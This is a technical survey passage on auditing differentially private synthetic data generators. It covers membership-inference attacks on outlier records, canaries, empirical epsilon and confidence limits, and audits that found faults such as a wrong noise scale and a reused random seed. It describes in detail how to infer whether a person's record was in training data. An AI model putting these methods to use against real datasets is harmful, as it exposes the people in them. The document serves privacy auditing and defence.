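At δ = 0.00001, noise with a standard deviation of 1 corresponds to an ε a little above 4, and a standard deviation of 5 to about 0.7. The noise protects the beekeeper far more than it protects Alice, who was not very exposed without it, but attacks on him still reach the limit that differential privacy allows, while attacks on her stay below it. The gap almost disappears at a small ε because the limit is low. An attacker who knew all the other records would do equally well against both.

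An unusual person also tends to fall into rare cells in many marginals, so an attacker can combine the evidence from each. Neural generators have a related problem. Vitaly Feldman has argued that a model may need to memorize rare examples to perform well on data with many unusual cases.

Deleting the outliers before training is not a simple fix. Research on classifiers found that removing the most vulnerable records made some of the remaining ones more vulnerable, because some records will always be unusual compared with the rest. Choosing which records to delete also requires reading the raw data, so the privacy guarantee would have to cover that step.

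### Finding the exposed records

Attacking one record with shadow models took Meeus, Guépin and colleagues (2023) between 1.5 and 6 hours of computing in *Achilles' Heels*, so attacking every record in a dataset of 1,000 could take up to 250 days. Researchers therefore attack only a handful of records, and their results depend on which ones they choose. Stadler and colleagues picked outliers by a rare value in one column. Houssiau and colleagues picked the record with the lowest likelihood, treating the columns as independent. Both rules can miss a retired 19-year-old, because neither being retired nor being 19 is rare on its own.

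Meeus and colleagues instead scored each record by its average distance to its five nearest neighbours in the private data:

V(x) = (1/5) · Σ d(x, xⱼ), over the five records xⱼ closest to x.

The distance d ranges from 0, for identical records, to 1. It combines the similarity of the categorical columns with that of the numerical columns, weighted by the number of columns of each kind. The attack was then run on the ten highest-scoring records and on ten chosen by each of the other rules. The generators, Synthpop and BayNet, had no DP guarantee. The table gives the average AUC.

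| How the ten targets were chosen | UK census, Synthpop | UK census, BayNet | US census, Synthpop | US census, BayNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Rare value in one column | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Lowest likelihood | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Distance to neighbours | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

An auditor who attacked ten random people in the UK data from BayNet would have reported almost no leakage, even though ten other people in the same data were badly exposed. The result changed little with the number of neighbours or the type of distance.

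They also tested PrivBayes, the DP version of BayNet. The attack failed at ε = 1, found exposed records at ε = 10 and worked well at ε = 100. In the beekeeper's row of the first table, the outlier's extra exposure likewise shrinks as the ceiling falls.

A high distance score is a useful warning, but records with low scores can also be vulnerable. *The DCR Delusion* (2025) attacked all 1,000 target records in one of these setups, BayNet on the US census data, and reached an AUC of at least 0.8 on 54 records and at least 0.6 on 200. Selecting the top 100 by distance score would have missed at least half of those 200. Every synthetic dataset in the test had passed the usual distance-based privacy checks.

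### An audit of private synthetic text

The largest study of unusual records under differential privacy concerns text. Sun and colleagues used four collections: 604 clinical discharge summaries, 5,102 social media posts about drug side effects, 3,876 items of financial news and 4,942 EU legal documents. They compared three kinds of generator, all built on a language model with about a billion parameters:

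- DP-Gen fine-tunes the model on the private documents with noised gradients.
- Aug-PE never trains on the documents. It prompts the model for text and keeps revising it to match noisy statistics of the private collection.
- EPSVec leaves the model's weights alone and adds a noisy vector, computed from the private documents, to its internal activations as it writes.

Each generator ran at ε = 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 and once without DP noise. The targets were outliers (documents far from the rest in a numerical representation of their meaning), documents with rare labels, or random documents. No target appeared more than once in the training data. For every combination of settings, the researchers produced 100 releases, about half with a target in the training data. They tried 32 scores for each of the three attackers described earlier. Each score measured how closely the synthetic text matched the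 target in wording or meaning.

Without DP, fine-tuning leaked heavily on three of the four collections, where the best score for outliers reached an AUC of 0.79 to 0.83 and identified 34% to 61% of members at a false positive rate of 5%. On the fourth, the clinical summaries, the best AUC was 0.64. With DP, the best AUCs for all three generators were mostly between 0.55 and 0.65. Aug-PE and EPSVec had leaked little even without noise, and adding it barely changed their results.

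The next table compares the highest figures for outliers in fine-tuned text with the ceiling that the privacy budget implies. Both true positive rates are at a false positive rate of 5%. When the target is absent, another document takes its place, so the ceiling is the one for replacement, which uses 2ε.

| ε | Highest AUC measured | Highest TPR measured | Highest TPR allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.60 | 18% | 99.97% |
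| 2 | 0.63 | 13% | 98% |
| 1 | 0.65 | 13% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 16% | 14% |

At ε = 4, the attacks stayed far below the differential privacy bound. At ε = 0.5, one exceeded it, which should be impossible if the guarantee holds. The most likely reason is chance. With about 50 members per setting, a TPR of 16% is about 8 documents, and the researchers acknowledge that they chose the best of 32 scores after seeing all the results. The AUC of an uninformative score would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of roughly 0.05, so the best of 32 could easily be close to 0.6.

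Two other results also suggest that much of the remaining measured leakage is chance. Real leakage should fall as ε decreases, but the AUC did not fall when ε went from 4 to 0.5. Sun and colleagues built an attack that combined all the scores without looking at the test cases. It still reached 0.69 to 0.79 on the three leaky collections without DP, but with DP it typically reached only 0.44 to 0.57, about as good as guessing.

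### Does noise protect outliers less?

Sun and colleagues conclude that DP protects unusual documents less than ordinary ones. Without DP, the fine-tuned model memorized so broadly that outliers were no easier to attack than random documents in two of the three collections. At ε = 4, the attack AUC was higher for outliers in all three, by 0.02 to 0.06. Part of this difference may come from the calculation, because the figure for random documents pools three groups and chance inflates the best score less on pooled data.

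These comparisons also judge each group only against non-members of its own kind. To compare documents directly, the researchers merged the outliers with random documents and attacked them all against the same non-members. They did this for two settings that had already shown a gap:

- For the legal documents without DP, the attack identified 50% of the outliers and 12% of the random documents at a false positive rate of 5%.
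- For the social media posts at ε = 4, it identified 7% and 3%, a difference that could be chance. The AUC was 0.13 higher for outliers, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.24.

The second result is the best evidence in the study that outliers remain more exposed under DP, though it rests on one setting.

The study also measured how leakage is spread within a group. It defined a document's vulnerability as its average score when it was in the training data minus its average score when it was not. For fine-tuning with DP, the most vulnerable tenth of the documents typically accounted for about 40% of the total positive vulnerability, compared with 30% without DP and 10% if vulnerability were spread evenly.

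However, 10% is the wrong comparison if the measurements are noisy. If a generator leaked nothing and each document's measured vulnerability were a random draw from a normal distribution centred on zero, the top tenth would still carry about 44% of the positive total. Each group had only 19 to 36 usable documents, so the top tenth was two to four documents. The researchers call the evidence that DP concentrates leakage suggestive rather than conclusive.

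The documents in the top tenth also changed between releases, and a document's vulnerability under one generator was almost unrelated to its vulnerability under the others. None of five properties that a data holder could check in advance, including length and distance from the other documents, reliably predicted vulnerability. Sun and colleagues infer that the generator determines which records leak, so a data holder has to audit each release. Noise in the measurements would produce the same pattern. In a group this small, the test could have detected only correlations of about 0.33 or more.

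This is compatible with the findings on census tables. *Achilles' Heels* gave the attacker 4,000 practice releases for each target and used generators without DP, so there was much more leakage to measure. For DP text, nobody has yet shown a reliable way to identify the exposed records in advance.

### Planting records that are easy to detect

An auditor can create *canaries*, artificial records designed to be easy to detect, instead of searching for exposed records. The auditor adds a random half of the canaries to the training data and tests whether an attack can tell them from the other half. This way, the auditor can test thousands of canaries in one training run without targeting any real person's record.

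Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, used canaries to audit text from a language model that they had fine-tuned on movie reviews or news articles. They had two ways to score a canary from the synthetic text alone:

- The similarity score compares the canary with every synthetic text and averages the similarity of the closest few.
- The word-pair score estimates how likely the canary's wording is, given the synthetic text. In the simplest version, the probability that word b follows word a is (C(ab) + 1)/(C(a) + V), where C(ab) and C(a) count how often the pair and the first word occur in the synthetic text and V is the size of the vocabulary. The added 1 keeps an unseen pair from getting a probability of zero. Multiplying the probabilities along the canary gives its score.

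The attacker then divides the score by its average over a few reference models, some trained with the canary and some without, so that a canary made of common phrases doesn't look like a member. Against models fine-tuned without DP noise, the attacks reached an AUC of 0.71 on the movie reviews and 0.66 on the news. A canary had to appear eight times as often in the training data to be as exposed to an attacker who saw only the synthetic text as to one with access to the model.

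Meeus and colleagues also found that the usual canaries, which are strings of improbable words, work poorly in attacks on synthetic text. A model memorizes these strings distinctly, so they are the easiest to detect in the model itself, but a model asked for movie reviews almost never produces them. Canaries that begin like an ordinary review and end improbably worked better. The model is likely to start a similar sentence, and may then continue it with the memorized ending.

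### Training a second model on the synthetic text

A canary may also influence the synthetic text without any of its phrases appearing there, by making related words or topics slightly more common. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Nicole Mitchell and colleagues at Google looked for this diffuse influence with a second language model:

1. They fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter model on about 466,000 emails from the energy company Enron, after replacing some of them with copies of 3,000 canaries. They kept 3,000 similar canaries out.
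2. They sampled 100,000 synthetic emails from the model.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the synthetic emails only.
4. They scored each canary by how much more probable it was under this second model than under the original one.

Their own canaries were emails written by a language model at a high temperature, which makes it choose unlikely words more often. The table compares the attack with the word-pair score, using the value of μ that matches the attack's measured error rates. For scale, μ = 2.5 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.96.

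| Canaries | Copies of each | μ, word pairs | μ, second model | TPR at 1% FPR, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written, temperature 2 | 10 | 0.16 | 2.50 | 33% |
| Real emails | 10 | 0.23 | 1.45 | 12% |
| Random words | 10 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 2.4% |
| Machine-written, temperature 2 | 3 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 2.4% |

The word-pair attack did little better than guessing, partly because the Google team ran it without reference models. A data holder who relied on this attack would have missed a near-total leak.

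All of these results on synthetic text come from models trained without DP. The paper includes some training with noised gradients, but those attacks targeted the model, not its output, and the noise was tiny. The formal guarantee was a μ of about 13,000, or 572 under a more realistic assumption, even though a μ of 5 already allows almost perfect detection. None of these studies tried the second-model attack on text from a generator with a meaningful privacy budget.

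### Do extreme records exaggerate the risk?

Amin, Das and colleagues (2026) argue in *Phantoms and Disclosures* that results for planted, unusual records are hard to translate into the risk for real ones. Their audit, also from Google, plants no records. They randomly divide the real records into a training half and a held-out half, generate synthetic text from the training half, and count how many rare details from each half appear in it. A held-out person's phone number can appear by coincidence, which they call a phantom disclosure. In synthetic financial documents from a model fine-tuned without DP, 763 pieces of personal information matched a real record, but 271 of them came from held-out records.

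With noised gradients at ε = 10, the same test found 26 matches, 15 from the training half and 11 from the held-out half, which is consistent with chance. None of their tests on the three collections found significant leakage at that budget, but the canary attack from *The Canary's Echo*, which they ran for comparison, reached an AUC of 0.56 on one collection.

The objection is strong, especially when the auditor plants each canary ten times. By group privacy, ten copies can raise μ tenfold, so a measured μ of 2.50 is compatible with a μ of 0.25 for a record that appears once. Few people have ten identical records in a dataset or write emails that resemble text sampled from a language model at a high temperature. We can therefore infer almost nothing about the risk to an ordinary employee from an AUC of 0.96 on such canaries.

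But canaries can also understate the risk. Amin and colleagues had a language model rewrite newspaper readers' comments, without DP, and tried to identify the originals. The canary attack had an AUC of 0.51. Their own attack, which compared meanings, had an AUC of 0.93 on real comments, because the rewriting had changed the words but kept the content.

A DP guarantee covers everyone, including people with unusual records. A single record that leaks more than ε allows is enough to refute it, so an extreme canary is a fair test. Auditors of tabular generators build worst-case datasets for the same reason. Meeus, Guépin and colleagues add that EU data protection law requires a data holder to consider every person in the data when judging whether a release is anonymous. A low average risk does not meet that standard if a few people are easy to identify.

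An extreme record is therefore suited to testing whether the guarantee holds, but not to estimating a typical person's risk. To estimate that risk, an auditor should attack real records that each appear once, and report the results for unusual people separately from the average. Sun and colleagues designed their audit this way, though it would need many more releases per setting to measure the small differences that remain under DP.

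## Testing the guarantee against the strongest attacker

A privacy audit runs an algorithm many times under conditions that favour the attacker and measures how well the attacker does. The auditor chooses the dataset and the target record, and may also read the fitted generator or interfere with its training, because the DP guarantee covers all of this. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes an audit's result as a lower bound on the true ε and δ, which means that an audit can show a claimed guarantee is false but can't prove that it holds.

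### From an attack to an empirical ε

An audit of a generator usually goes like this:

1. Choose two neighbouring datasets, D with Alice's record and D′ without it.
2. Fit the generator thousands of times on each, with fresh random noise every time, and sample a synthetic dataset from each fit.
3. Use most of these runs to train a classifier that scores how strongly a release points to D.
4. Use some other runs to choose the threshold above which the attack calls Alice a member.
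5. Apply the attack to the remaining runs and count its errors. A false positive is a run on D′ that the attack attributes to D, and a false negative is a run on D that it attributes to D′.
6. Put confidence limits on the two error rates and convert them into a value of ε.

The last step is needed because an attack can look good by luck. Auditors replace each measured error rate with an upper confidence limit, usually the Clopper-Pearson limit. For k errors in n runs, this is the true error rate at which k or fewer errors would occur with a probability of only 2.5%. The two limits then hold together with at least 95% confidence. Write ᾱ for the limit on the false positive rate and β̄ for the limit on the false negative rate. Solving the two DP inequalities for ε gives the *empirical ε*:

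ε_emp = max{ ln((1 − β̄ − δ)/ᾱ), ln((1 − ᾱ − δ)/β̄), 0 }.

Suppose an attack makes 30 false positives in 1,000 runs on D′ and 400 false negatives in 1,000 runs on D. With δ close to 0, the measured rates of 3% and 40% would give a lower bound on ε of ln(0.60/0.03), or 3.0. The auditor instead uses the upper confidence limits, 4.3% and 43.1%, and reports ln(0.569/0.0426), or 2.6.

The number of runs limits what an audit can show. Suppose the attack makes no errors in 1,000 runs on each dataset. If its true error rate were p, it would make no errors with probability (1 − p)^1000, which equals 2.5% when p is 0.37%. Both limits are therefore 0.37%, and

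ε_emp = ln(0.9963/0.0037) ≈ 5.6.

A generator that published the raw data would get the same result. Other ways of computing the limits raise the maximum only a little. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues put it between 5.6 and 6.25 for the same perfect attack, depending on the method. Ten times as many runs adds ln 10, or 2.3, so the auditor needs about 100,000 runs on each side to show an ε of 10. Ponomareva and colleagues highly encourage auditing for releases with ε between 1 and 10, and call it paramount above 10. But an audit of ordinary size cannot return an ε of 10, the top of that range.

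Auditors can avoid this limit if they know that the generator uses Gaussian noise. They then compute an *empirical μ*,

μ_emp = Φ⁻¹(1 − ᾱ) − Φ⁻¹(β̄),

and convert it to ε at the chosen δ. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, introduced this method. They compare it to estimating the mean and variance of normally distributed data from a few samples, then working out how often extreme values occur without ever seeing one. The attack with 30 false positives and 400 false negatives gives μ = 1.89, which corresponds to an ε of about 9.3 at δ = 0.00001. The general formula gave only 2.6 for the same errors.

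Annamalai and colleagues estimate that auditing ε = 10 takes millions of observations with the general formula and about 22 with the Gaussian one. The 22 is a minimum because it assumes an attack that never errs, and the best attack on a generator with μ = 2 errs 16% of the time. The Gaussian formula is also invalid for generators with other kinds of noise, so auditors have to use the general formula for PrivBayes, which uses Laplace noise.

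### How to read the result

If the empirical ε is above the claimed one, then at the chosen level of confidence the guarantee is false. Either the code departs from the algorithm or the proof is wrong. The empirical ε does not show where the fault is, so Annamalai and colleagues had to read the source code to find the causes of the violations they detected.

An audit is *tight* if the empirical ε is close to the claimed one. In that case, the proof can't be improved much, and a fault that noticeably increased the leakage would have pushed the empirical ε above the claimed value.

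An empirical ε far below the claimed one is hard to interpret. The generator may leak less than its proof allows, but the attack may also be weak, the target may be hard to detect in the dataset, or there may be too few runs. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*, a review of 45 papers, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025) point out that an audit is of little use for finding bugs if it passes software that leaks twice the permitted amount.

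A 95% confidence level means that a correct generator fails the audit at most 5% of the time. It does not limit how often a faulty generator passes, which depends on how tight the audit is. The same review is therefore too generous when it suggests that an audit that finds no violation assures users, at the audit's confidence level, that the software is private. Auditors who want fewer false alarms can demand more confidence, and the review mentions 99.999% for critical applications. With 1,000 runs on each side, raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.999% lowers the highest ε that a perfect attack can show from 5.6 to 4.4.

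### Choosing the threshold fairly

Step 4 of the procedure uses separate runs because an auditor who tries 100 thresholds on the test runs and reports the best result has 100 chances to be lucky, so the 95% confidence no longer holds. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, found this mistake in many published audits. When they recalculated the results, the audits without a correction exceeded the theoretical limit up to four times as often as their confidence level implied. Valid methods gave lower bounds on ε 5% to 93% smaller. Nobody had noticed because most audits are so loose that even an inflated bound stays below the claimed ε.

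Setting aside some runs to choose the threshold solves the problem but leaves fewer runs for the test. An auditor who wants to use every run for both has to widen the confidence limits instead. One way is to fix a list of thresholds in advance and divide the permitted 5% error among them. With 100 thresholds and 1,000 runs per side, an auditor with a perfect attack can then show at most ε = 4.8. Another way is to add the same margin to each measured error rate, which covers every possible threshold at once. For 1,000 runs per side the margin is 4.3 percentage points, which reduces the maximum to 3.1.

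### The first large audit of private generators

Annamalai and colleagues carried out the first large audit of differentially private tabular generators in 2024. They tested two implementations each of PrivBayes, MST and DPWGAN. The MST and DPWGAN versions labelled "NIST" are the original entries to a 2018 contest held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, where experts checked them for privacy violations. The others come from software libraries: DataSynthesizer and the company Hazy for PrivBayes, Smartnoise for MST and Synthcity for DPWGAN.

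For each experiment they trained 10,000 models. They used 6,000 to train the attack, 2,000 to choose the threshold and 2,000 for the test, so their results avoid the threshold problem. On a server with 32 processor cores, this took 35 minutes for Hazy's PrivBayes and more than 14 hours for the NIST version of MST.

The researchers first tested ordinary datasets of 1,000 records. To find an exposed target, they ran a small attack on each of the 100 records farthest from their neighbours and chose the record with the highest AUC. They then compared two release-only attacks, one based on distance to the closest synthetic record and the other from TAPAS. Over 24 experiments, the TAPAS attack detected 16 violations and the distance attack detected 7. In the nine cases that only TAPAS caught, its AUC was at least 0.95, while the distance attack's was about 0.5. A data holder who checked only distances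 would have approved generators that revealed the target's membership to the TAPAS attack.

These violations occurred because four of the implementations read the allowed column values from the data. The two NIST versions, which did not do this, had an empirical ε of about 0 at claimed ε values of both 1 and 4.

To find out whether the implementations leaked information in other ways, the researchers built worst-case datasets, which the guarantee also has to cover. They gave D and D′ the same allowed column values to rule out the fault they had already found. They shrank the data to two records besides the target, since one row has far more influence on a synthetic table when the dataset has three rows than when it has a thousand. An empty dataset would have been more extreme, but none of the implementations could generate data from one. Crashing on an empty dataset is itself a violation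 of DP, because the crash reveals that the dataset was empty.

They also tried reducing the table to three columns and including the target once in one dataset and twice in the other. The best combination depended on the software as well as the algorithm. With a release-only attack at ε = 4, Hazy's PrivBayes gave 1.38 on the small, narrow dataset and 2.64 when the target was also repeated. Repeating the target made almost no difference for DataSynthesizer's PrivBayes.

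The next table gives the paper's summary figures at a claimed ε of 4. Individual experiments gave slightly different results, which for the stronger attackers were 3.35, 3.22 and 2.88.

| Implementation | Release only | Stronger attacker | What the stronger attacker had |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrivBayes (Hazy) | 2.64 | 3.23 | The fitted generator |
| MST (Smartnoise) | 0.00 | 3.10 | The fitted generator |
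| DPWGAN (NIST) | 0.00 | 3.02 | Control of training |

In the model-access attack on MST, the attacker subtracts the true counts for D from the noisy counts stored in the generator and adds up the differences. These differences are only noise if the generator was trained on D, but they are also shifted by the missing record if it was trained on D′. A classifier trained on thousands of practice generators learns to tell the two cases apart.

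The NIST version of MST gave a looser result of 2.06. Annamalai and colleagues suspect that leakage is harder to detect because MST merges rare values before it measures pairs of columns. MST merges more values at small ε, where the results were also looser.

Each audit also fixed the generator's structure in advance (the Bayesian network for PrivBayes and the choice of marginals for MST). The experiments on worst-case data therefore tested the noise on the counts but not the step that selects what to count.

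### Why the GAN needed an attacker who controls training

With access to the fitted DPWGAN model, the attacker used the trained discriminator to score how real Alice's record looked, expecting it to be overconfident about records it was trained on. The privacy leakage this attack measured was still far below the claimed ε.

The privacy proof covers the case where the attacker sees every noisy update and Alice's gradient has the maximum length c at every step. Her real gradient is often shorter than c, and its direction changes from step to step. The final weights combine thousands of updates, so most of the evidence available to that attacker is no longer visible in them.

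A training-control attacker avoids these obstacles. Annamalai and colleagues adapted an attack by Nasr and colleagues in which the auditor replaces Alice's gradient at every step with a *canary gradient*, which has length c and is nonzero in only one coordinate. After each step, the auditor measures how far the discriminator's weights moved along that coordinate, then adds up these movements over all of training.

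In a simplified version where every record takes part in every step, the calculation is short. With Alice in the data, each step adds c to the total. The noise in each step has standard deviation σc, so over T steps the total shifts by Tc and its noise has standard deviation σc√T. The attacker has to tell apart two normal distributions whose means differ by

Tc/(σc√T) = √T/σ

standard deviations. One step has μ = 1/σ, and the composition rule for Gaussian DP gives √(T/σ²) = √T/σ for T steps, which is the same number. The attack therefore uses up the entire budget. In real training each record joins only a random share of the steps, which reduces both the leakage and the ε that the proof assigns.

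For claimed ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 10, this attack gave empirical values of 0.56, 1.29, 2.88 and 8.31. The last is above 5.6 because the auditors worked with μ. Part of the remaining gap between the claimed and empirical values may come from how they measured the updates. DPWGAN's training software does not expose its gradients, so they used the change in the weights, which also includes a running average that the optimizer adds.

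Nasr and colleagues obtained tight results for classifiers on ordinary datasets, but Annamalai and colleagues needed both the canary gradient and a worst-case dataset to get them for the GAN. More access does not always make an attack better. One fault in the NIST version of DPWGAN was that it used the dataset's size without adding noise. The release-only attack detected this fault, but both of the stronger attacks missed it because they examined only the discriminator.

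### A wrong noise scale and a reused random seed

Version 0.1.4 of DataSynthesizer added too little noise in PrivBayes. A privacy researcher had found the mistake by reading the code. Annamalai and colleagues checked whether an audit could have found it automatically, using the model-access attack:

| Claimed ε | Empirical ε | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.03 | Violation detected |
| 2 | 3.92 | Violation detected |
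| 4 | Above 4 | Violation detected, but its size understated |
| 10 | Below 10 | Violation missed |

The true ε was about twice the claimed one, and the audit measured this correctly at claimed values of 1 and 2. With 1,000 runs per side, even a perfect attack can show an ε of at most 5.6. At a claimed ε of 4, the true value of about 8 was above this limit, and at a claimed ε of 10, even the claimed value was above it.

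Only a tight audit can find a mistake of this kind, because the noise still hides a good deal. If the attack had recovered 40% of the true leakage, which is more than many published attacks recover, it would have returned an ε of 0.8. That is below the claimed ε of 1, so the faulty software would have passed.

The second fault was much cruder. Synthcity's version of DPWGAN used the same random seed every time so that users could reproduce their results, and its sample code did not mention this. The seed determines the random numbers, so the algorithm added the same noise in every run. An attacker who has both candidate datasets can run the software on each and see which output matches the published table. Even the release-only attack detected the fault on every worst-case dataset. The same mistake had appeared in an example for JAX, a Google library for machine learning.

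Annamalai and colleagues reported the faults to the developers in February 2024. By May, the latest version of Synthcity still reused the seed.

### A tight audit of MST and AIM at ε = 1

The 2024 audit was loosest for MST at small budgets, where the noise is large and the attacker's advantage is small. In their April 2026 paper, Ganev and colleagues tested MST and AIM at ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, which is μ = 0.45 under the generators' own accounting. Their attack gave an empirical μ of 0.43.

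They simplified the problem in several ways:

- D′ contained ten identical records, (0, 0, 0), and D added one target record, (1, 1, 1). The target was the only record with a 1 in any column, so it stood out in every marginal.
- The generators measured only the three single columns, fixed in advance. The entire budget went to the Gaussian noise on these counts.
- The step that merges rare values was off.
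- The attacker saw both a synthetic table of 50 rows and the noisy counts.

With these restrictions MST and AIM become the same algorithm, so this is a single audit. It tests the shared step that adds noise to counts, but not the random selection of marginals, where the two generators differ and where a mistake in AIM's more complicated budgeting would likely be.

The gap between 0.43 and 0.45 is too small to interpret, because the test used 2,000 runs for each dataset, and at that size chance alone moves an estimate of μ by about 0.04. The reported bound also comes from a Bayesian method, adapted from Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, that treats the two error rates jointly. This usually gives a tighter bound than separate confidence limits, but the method does not strictly guarantee how often such bounds will be correct. The result still shows clearly that the noise leaks about as much as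 the proof permits.

An audit of this generator is easier to read in μ than in ε. The generators add more noise than their budget requires. At δ = 0.01, a Gaussian mechanism with μ = 0.45 satisfies DP with ε = 0.80, so a perfect audit would return 0.80 for a claimed ε of 1. An auditor could mistake the difference for a weak attack. Extra noise may also explain part of the gap between 3.10 and 4 in the 2024 audit of MST.

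Earlier audits of MST at ε = 1 had returned zero, which Ganev and colleagues attribute to the choice of threshold. Picking the threshold with the highest estimated μ on the validation runs tends to select one whose estimate is high by chance, because estimates at extreme thresholds depend on a handful of runs and vary widely.

If a generator has a true μ of 0.45 and the threshold is so low that the attack labels only 0.2% of members as non-members, it labels 0.76% of non-members as non-members. In 2,000 test runs with members and 2,000 with non-members, that is about 4 runs and 15 runs. With 95% confidence, the auditor can conclude only that the attack gives this label to at most 0.51% of members and at least 0.42% of non-members. These bounds are compatible with no leakage, so the empirical μ is zero. With a threshold halfway between the two means, the attack misclassifies about 41% of members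 and 41% of non-members. Both error counts are in the hundreds, and the empirical μ at the same confidence level is 0.34.

Ganev and colleagues instead chose the threshold with the highest advantage on the validation runs, which changes smoothly and avoids the extremes. Their result shows that MST only appeared to leak almost nothing at ε = 1 because of how auditors had measured the leakage.

All of these audits need thousands of runs, which is practical for small tables but not for large neural networks. Steinke and colleagues proposed auditing with many canaries in a single run. Such audits need little compute but are loose, and Annamalai and colleagues did not see how to apply them to generators. The 2025 review found that only audits of simple mechanisms, such as adding Gaussian noise to one number, are tight while also needing little compute and no changes to the software.

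### Does it help to release only samples?

The two audits of MST seem to disagree about an attacker who sees only the synthetic table. In 2024, such an attacker found nothing at ε = 4, while one with the fitted generator reached an ε of 3.10. In 2026, Ganev and colleagues let the generators measure pairs of columns and repeated the attack without access to the noisy counts. The empirical μ was 0.43, about the same as with access. They did not rerun the test at ε = 4, so it is unclear how much of the earlier gap came from the choice of threshold.

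The dataset's small size, 10 or 11 records, explains much of the 2026 result. When three single-column marginals share a budget of μ = 0.45, the noise on each count has a standard deviation of √3/0.45, or 3.9 records. Sampling 50 synthetic rows adds an error of at most 7 percentage points to each column's shares, or about 0.7 of a real record. Because this sampling error is so much smaller than the DP noise, the synthetic table reveals nearly everything the noisy counts do.

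With 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic records, the sampling error for the cell in the earlier example was 6.3 records, which is larger than this DP noise, so releasing only samples would make the attack noticeably harder. But the DP guarantee does not include this protection, because it has to hold for the tiny dataset too.

Theorists have asked whether a guarantee can include the extra protection, an effect they call *privacy amplification*. *Privacy Amplification Through Synthetic Data* (Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues, 2025) gave the first formal results for a very simple generator. The generator is a matrix of weights with Gaussian noise added, and it makes each synthetic record by multiplying the matrix by a list of d input numbers.

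If the attacker chooses the inputs, there is no privacy amplification. One record shifts the weights in some direction, and the attacker can pick inputs that point the same way. A single output can then leak as much as the whole weight matrix. This matters for services that let users supply inputs to a differentially private model.

If the inputs are random and secret, releasing a few records leaks much less than releasing the weights. The 2025 paper measures leakage by Rényi divergence, which grows with the square of μ for Gaussian noise. For l records with n columns each, the leakage is roughly

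nl / (2(d − n))

of what the full matrix leaks, as long as d is much larger than n and l. With d = 1,000 inputs and 10 columns, 50 records leak about a quarter as much as the matrix, which corresponds to half the μ. At 200 records the ratio reaches 1 and the advantage is gone. A useful synthetic dataset normally has many more rows than that.

Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues (2026) proved in *Privacy Amplification Persists under Unlimited Synthetic Data Release* that, for the same kind of generator, an attacker with unlimited synthetic records cannot always reconstruct the generator. When the data has a single column, for example, the generator is a list V of d noisy weights, and each synthetic value is a weighted sum of random normal inputs. This sum is normal, with mean zero and variance equal to the squared length of V, so even infinitely many values reveal only V's length. If Alice's record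 mainly changes V's direction, the length barely changes and the attacker learns almost nothing about her.

When one record has only a small effect on the weights, the leakage from unlimited records is at most

2R² / (2R² + d − 1)

of the leakage from the weights themselves. R is the length of the weights before the noise, measured in standard deviations of that noise. With d = 10 and R = 1, the ratio is at most 0.18, which is substantial protection. With R = 10, the limit is 0.96. If the weights can be arbitrarily large, the protection disappears, because a record that lengthens a long V is as easy to detect from the samples as from V itself. A data holder can claim the benefit only after capping the size of the weights.

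In their 2026 paper, Pierquin and colleagues also tested whether the effect extends to neural networks. They trained variational autoencoders, which turn short lists of random numbers into records, using noised gradients and the worst-case datasets from the 2024 audit. They then attacked the synthetic data with TAPAS. As they released more records, the AUC rose quickly and then levelled off, and it levelled off lower when the list of random numbers was longer. Both patterns match the theory for linear generators, but they don't guarantee a limit on attack success, since a better attack might keep improving with more records.

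The theory is of little use for MST and AIM, whose fitted model is a table of probabilities for combinations of column values. An attacker with enough synthetic rows can estimate these probabilities to any desired accuracy, and no part of them stays hidden as the direction of V does. That attacker is therefore in nearly the same position as one who has the generator. For these generators, data holders should report the ε of the fitted model and not rely on any further protection from sampling, which they cannot quantify.

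## How preprocessing the data can void the guarantee

The audits whose estimates came close to the claimed ε used the same allowed column values for both neighbouring datasets, fixed in advance. Published software often reads those values from the private records instead. When it does, it adds no noise and does not count this step against the privacy budget, so the leak can be far larger than the budget permits.

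### The assumption behind the proofs

The *data domain* of a column is the set of values it can take, given as a minimum and maximum for a numerical column and a list of categories for any other. MST, AIM and PrivBayes need the domain before they start, because they count records in cells and the domain determines which cells exist. Numerical columns also need *discretization*, which cuts the range between the minimum and maximum into bins.

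The privacy proofs for these generators assume the data is already in this form. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025), a paper on neural generators, states the assumption that the set of possible values of each column is public. In practice, most software takes that set from the records. According to Ganev and colleagues in *The Importance of Being Discrete*, the original PrivBayes work did this, and the paper that introduced AIM says it had to "cheat" by looking at the dataset. MST began as an entry to the NIST contest, where the data was already binned and the domain was public, so the problem appeared only when people ran it on other data.

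Stadler and colleagues attribute the habit of reading ranges and categories from the data to convenience, since it saves users from specifying them all. The habit is still common. *CoRTeC* (2026), a method for releasing noisy counts that any generator can use, treats the domain as public but notes that some of its runs read category lists from the data.

### One column, step by step

Take a numerical column in a table of 4,898 records. Alice's value is 289, nobody else's is above 146.5, and the lowest is 0. A typical program then does the following:

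1. It reads the minimum and maximum, 0 and 289.
2. It cuts this range into 20 equal bins, each 14.45 wide.
3. It replaces every value with the number of its bin.
4. It fits the generator to the bin numbers, with noise, and samples new bin numbers.
5. It turns each sampled bin number back into a value by drawing a random number from inside the bin.

If Alice's record is missing, the program finds a maximum of 146.5 and makes bins 7.325 wide, so every synthetic value lies between 0 and 146.5. If her record is included, nine of the 20 bins lie entirely above 146.5, and a synthetic value from any of those nine would be impossible without her record.

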